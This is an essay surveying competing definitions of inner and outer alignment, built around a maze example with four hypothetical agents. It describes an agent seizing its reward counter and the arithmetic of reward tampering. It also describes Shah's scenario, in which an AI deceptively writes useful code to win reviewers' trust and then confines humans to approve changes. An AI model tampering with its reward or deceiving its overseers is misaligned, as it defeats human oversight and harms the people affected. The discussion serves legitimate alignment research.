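John Wentworth proposed a different definition, in which the objective is the reward function together with the mix of situations over which training averages it. If a model does badly after release, either a bad policy scored well on that mix or training failed to find the best policy. Wentworth counts only the second case as an inner alignment failure.

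On this view, a red-seeker trained only on mazes with red doors is not an inner alignment failure, because it has a perfect training score and the engineers chose the wrong mazes. But if one training maze in ten had a blue door, and the engineers stopped before training had removed the red-seeking, the same agent would be an inner alignment failure. Wentworth applies this distinction to evolution. Modern contraceptives did not exist when our ancestors evolved, so their use is a generalisation failure. Masturbation was possible then, so it counts as an inner alignment failure.

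This candidate for the goal of training is the expected return on the training distribution. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes a similar choice. It says that training optimises a loss function plus a data distribution, and it defines the alignment problem as the gap between that and the true objective.

Richard Ngo objected that almost every plausible threat from AI involves a system gaining abilities it lacked in training. Nearly all failures would then count as outer ones, although people had coined "inner alignment" to pick out a worrying kind of generalisation failure. Wentworth was willing to treat generalisation separately from outer alignment, but argued that a good objective, good generalisation and complete optimisation would together guarantee a good system, whether or not it contained an optimizer. This argument is sound, but it leaves "inner alignment" as a name for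 something few people were worried about.

### A name for any unintended goal

Many writers now say inner alignment has failed whenever a model competently pursues something its developers didn't intend. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes the inner alignment problem as getting a model to pursue the intended objective even if the reward function is perfect. When the reward function is perfect, comparing the model with the function gives the same result as comparing it with the intention. The two differ in the survey's own example, in which a student comes to care about getting an A+ and cheats in the final exam. The survey counts this as a failure because the point of school is to learn, but if the goal were the grade that the school hands out, the student would share it perfectly.

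Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, defines an AI as inner aligned if its learned estimate of how good a plan is agrees with the reward the plan would eventually bring. Under this definition, an AI that correctly expected a huge reward from seizing its own reward counter would seem to count as inner aligned.

Other recent documents avoid the problem or keep the older meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned if its goals conflict with its developers' intentions, which can happen because the developers gave it a poor proxy or because it generalised wrongly from its training data. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats mesa-optimisation as the inner alignment problem and goal misgeneralisation as a separate one. Hubinger now uses the term more loosely. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) describes inner alignment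 without a base objective, as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons so that we can trust them in situations we can't check.

Comparing models with intentions still requires choosing a standard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. It recommends fixing the target in advance instead of reconstructing it from what happened.

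Shah quizzed at least ten full-time alignment researchers to test how consistently they used the terms. In the first scenario, an AI writes changes to a company's code and earns a reward whenever a human reviewer accepts one. The reviewers never make a mistake in training. After release, the AI builds farms where captive humans spend all day approving useless changes. The second scenario is the same, except that the AI was already planning this in training and wrote useful code to win the reviewers' trust. Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario only adds detail to the first, so the first can't clearly be outer misalignment if the second is clearly inner misalignment.

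The objective in this scenario is also unclear. If it was to write useful changes, the AI departed from it, but if it was to get reviewers to click "accept", the AI pursued it effectively. Shah concluded that people should stop sorting failures into inner and outer and instead talk about things like the quality of the feedback and the range of the data. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests the milder remedy of stating in advance what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for.

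### Four agents in one maze

The red-door maze can show how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose the designers want an agent that finds the exit. In every training maze, the exit is the only door and the only red object. The reward code gives 1 for reaching any door. In these mazes, the agent has no access to the counter that stores its reward.

We then put four trained agents into a new maze. It contains a blue door that opens into a cupboard, a red ball, an open archway that leads outside, and an unlocked terminal from which an agent can set the reward counter to 1,000. The counter is still running. Each agent can go to only one of these, and each chooses a different one. An agent matches a standard if it chooses the option that ranks highest by that standard.

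| Agent | Reward function as written | Reward signal as delivered | Score on the training data alone | Designers' intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks doors, so enters the cupboard | Match | No match | No verdict | No match |
| Seeks red things, so goes to the ball | No match | No match | No verdict | No match |
| Seizes the reward counter | No match | Match | No verdict | No match |
| Does what the designers meant, so leaves by the archway | No match | No match | No verdict | Match |

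The door-seeker matches the function as written because the code counts a cupboard door as a door. It doesn't match the reward signal, because it receives a reward of 1 when it could have received 1,000. It also doesn't match what the designers wanted, because it is still in the maze.

The red-seeker fails wherever there is a verdict, since this code checks for doors and not for red pixels.

The agent that seizes the counter gets the largest number anything in the maze can deliver, so it matches the signal, but it doesn't match the function because the reward code never gave points for using a terminal. In training, the agent went to doors because that was the only way to raise the counter.

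The last agent does what its designers hoped, but the code awards no points for an archway, so the agent scores 0 on the function and the counter doesn't move.

The four agents can't be told apart from the training data alone, because each walked to the red door in every maze and scored 1. The data contain no archways, cupboards or terminals, so they can't show that any of the agents has gone wrong. If "the signal" meant only the numbers that arrived during training, the signal column would be empty too. We can fill it in here because we let the counter keep running after training.

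The maze separates all four agents only because its exit is an archway rather than a door. If the exit had been a blue door and there had been no cupboard, the first and last agents would have behaved alike, and both would have matched the function and the intention. Many tests resemble this altered maze, which may be why the ambiguity often does no harm.

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo adjusts the definitions to handle two of these agents. The agent that seizes the counter earns a high reward, but an untampered reward function would score its behaviour very low. Ngo finds neither "inner" nor "outer" quite right for this case and puts it in a separate category of tampering failures. Ngo also counts low-scoring behaviour as inner misalignment only if it is undesirable. Without that condition, the agent that leaves by the archway would count as inner misaligned even though it did what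 everybody wanted.

The 2019 definition has no such condition. If the agent that leaves by the archway is a mesa-optimizer, it is inner misaligned with the function as written. The function is also not outer aligned with the designers' intention, but the two mismatches cancel out. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that developers will need some solution to both outer and inner alignment unless they can reliably prevent mesa-optimizers. This example suggests that solving both is not the only way to get a model that does what its designers want.

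Ngo also suggests classifying failures by their causes. A failure is mainly outer if correcting a few training rewards would have prevented it, and mainly inner if the model's built-in tendencies would have produced it under almost any rewards. With this definition, we don't need to ask how the reward function would score a new maze. But most failures have both kinds of cause, and the classification changes as developers get better at assigning rewards. Ngo regards that change as a strength, since turning an inner failure into an outer one is a step towards fixing it.

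### Asking for a training story

When Kokotajlo asked what GPT-3's base objective was, Hubinger replied that this was the wrong question. Hubinger would rather ask for its training story, an account of how training will go and what model will come out at the end. The story has two parts. The training goal describes how the desired model works inside, and the training rationale explains why training would produce that model instead of some other. (The "training goal" in this sense belongs to the developers. It is not a goal of the training process.)

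For the maze, the training goal might be a network that recognises openings to the outside, whatever their shape or colour, and plans a route to the nearest one. The rationale might be that the training mazes include doors of every colour, archways, cupboards and red balls, so a network with a cruder rule would often fail. A critic could object to the goal, perhaps because such a network would also leave through a third-floor window, or to the rationale, perhaps because a network could do equally well in these mazes by following draughts.

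Hubinger's later definitions, which Alex Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, treat inner and outer alignment as a special case of how to build an aligned model. Outer alignment means finding a loss or reward function such that a model that optimised for it would be desirable. Inner alignment means finding a rationale that results in such a model. Hubinger thinks the biggest mistake in the original terms was to presume that this is the right way to build an aligned model. It is an odd plan for a language model, since hardly anybody wants one whose only aim is accurate prediction. Developers hope that training on prediction will produce a model that generalises in a more useful way.

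Kokotajlo worried that training stories would make self-deception easier. Under the old terms, anyone building a powerful AI had to admit that their loss function didn't capture human values, because a philosopher could always find a difference between the two. With a training story, they could say that the model does what they meant, with "no funny business". Another participant replied that people can already deceive themselves this way, and that calling the account a story makes the danger more obvious.

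The better defence is that a training goal has to describe a mechanism, and "it does what I meant" doesn't describe one. This requirement can expose a weak plan. When one writer tried to compose a training story for a proposal to train agents in environments that reward cooperation, it became clear that the proposal didn't explain what would go on inside a reliably cooperative agent. Even with a good story, developers still need a way to check whether the finished network works as the story describes.

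### Misaligned on every reasonable reading

Kokotajlo was reluctant to give up terms that so many people used. He proposed keeping them, admitting that the base objective is a bit ambiguous, and listing the reasonable interpretations of it. It would then sometimes be unclear whether a model is aligned with the base objective. But the classic arguments for worrying about inner alignment can be read as arguments that a model may well be misaligned under every reasonable interpretation, in which case the ambiguity doesn't matter.

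Kokotajlo even made the ambiguity part of the argument. Someone who says we should expect to get what we train for can be asked whether they mean accurate prediction in general, accurate prediction on a particular dataset, or high reward. Whichever they choose, they should admit that the model might plausibly have learned one of the others. This is a good reply to a complacent critic, and the table supports it, since the same training history fits agents with four different aims.

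In the maze, however, only the red-seeker is definitely misaligned under this proposal, because each of the other agents matches one of the standards. The agent that seizes its reward counter would not count as misaligned if the reward signal was a reasonable reading, though most people would want to call it misaligned. We could rule that reading out as unreasonable, but we would need a reason. The obvious one is that nobody wanted the agent to seize the counter, which makes the designers' intention the real standard.

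We also can't count every reading that fits the scores. "Reach something red" fits all of them, so if we allowed it, even the red-seeker would be aligned. Kokotajlo could answer that people often judge what is reasonable, for example when they interpret a contract, and that they would agree on most cases. They seem likely to agree on "reach something red", which the code never mentions. It is less clear that they would agree on the signal, because some researchers define inner alignment by the reward that eventually arrives.

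Hubinger's complaint was different: the old terms suit a developer who wants a model that optimises a particular objective, but most people training language models don't want one. It may be true that a language model won't simply have predictive accuracy as its goal, but knowing this doesn't much help a developer who never wanted it to have that goal.

### Two harder problems

In his essay, Turner criticizes the plan behind the terms, which is to express what we want in a loss function as exactly as possible, train a model on it, and get the model to care about that objective and nothing else. Turner thinks each step is either unnecessary or much harder than it needs to be.

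Suppose we want an AI that makes diamonds, and we grade its plans by how many diamonds an expert thinks they will produce. An AI that is perfectly inner aligned with this grading procedure cares about the expert's opinion. It will prefer a plan that produces no diamonds if the expert rates that plan highest. We would then need a grading procedure that holds up against a very capable AI that we had trained to look for mistakes in it. Turner would rather train an AI that cares about diamonds. The loss function would be a tool for shaping the AI, so it wouldn't have to describe that goal.

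Turner argues that if the objective is the number a physical device outputs, no version of it is safe to maximise, because an agent with enough freedom to act can always raise the number by changing the device. A penalty for tampering doesn't solve this. Suppose an honest agent receives 1 per step for 1,000 steps. A tampering agent loses 50 per step for the first ten steps, while the penalty still works, and then makes the device output 100 per step for the other 990. The honest agent ends with 1,000 and the tampering agent with 98,500.

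Turner also returns to the point that people mostly don't pursue the reward their brains produce. A soldier, for example, may throw himself on a grenade to save his friends. By contrast, a patient with an electrode in her brain to relieve pain came closer to pursuing reward when she spent whole days stimulating herself and lost interest in her family. If this makes ordinary human values inner alignment failures, developers who insist on solving inner alignment rule out the only process known to have produced such values. Turner counts this as about one bit of evidence against the inner/outer approach, enough to double the odds against it. A modest estimate is appropriate because AI systems don't have to acquire values the way people do.

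One reader accepted most of this but thought it made alignment harder. If the loss function only nudges a network in various directions, developers have less control over the result than they would if it specified the goal. Turner imagines an opponent making a similar objection, that we know much more about designing reward functions than about shaping what a network values. Turner grants this but replies that we would need to know how to shape values anyway, because a network that cared only about its reward function would need a very particular internal structure, and nobody has explained how training would produce it. Relying on a reward function therefore doesn't avoid the problem of shaping values. That problem may still be hard, and Turner agrees that alignment still looks difficult.

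Turner accepts rewarding the result and thinking of training as a search for high reward in tasks like chess, where the rules define winning exactly and a program can check it. Turner is also less critical of a looser definition that Hubinger offered privately, on which an aligned model has the goal that the reward function describes. Imagine a person who watches an agent through a window and presses a reward button whenever it picks up a gold coin. The agent comes to care about gold coins. The rewards would have fitted "metal discs" just as well, and a convincing video could have fooled the person, but neither fact makes the agent misaligned on this definition. The reward function therefore "describes" what the person had in mind. Hubinger expected that, in practice, the person would need to give more rewards to rule out silver coins.

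Turner's criticism is strongest against developers who aim for a model that cares only about its reward function. It is a weaker reason to stop comparing a model with that function, because the comparison can help show what needs fixing. With the red-seeker, the reward code already distinguishes doors from red balls, so the engineers can add blue doors and red balls to the training mazes and leave the code alone. With the agent that walks into the cupboard, they have to change both the mazes and the code. New mazes with the old code would teach it to prefer cupboards to archways, and new code with the old mazes would produce the same agent.
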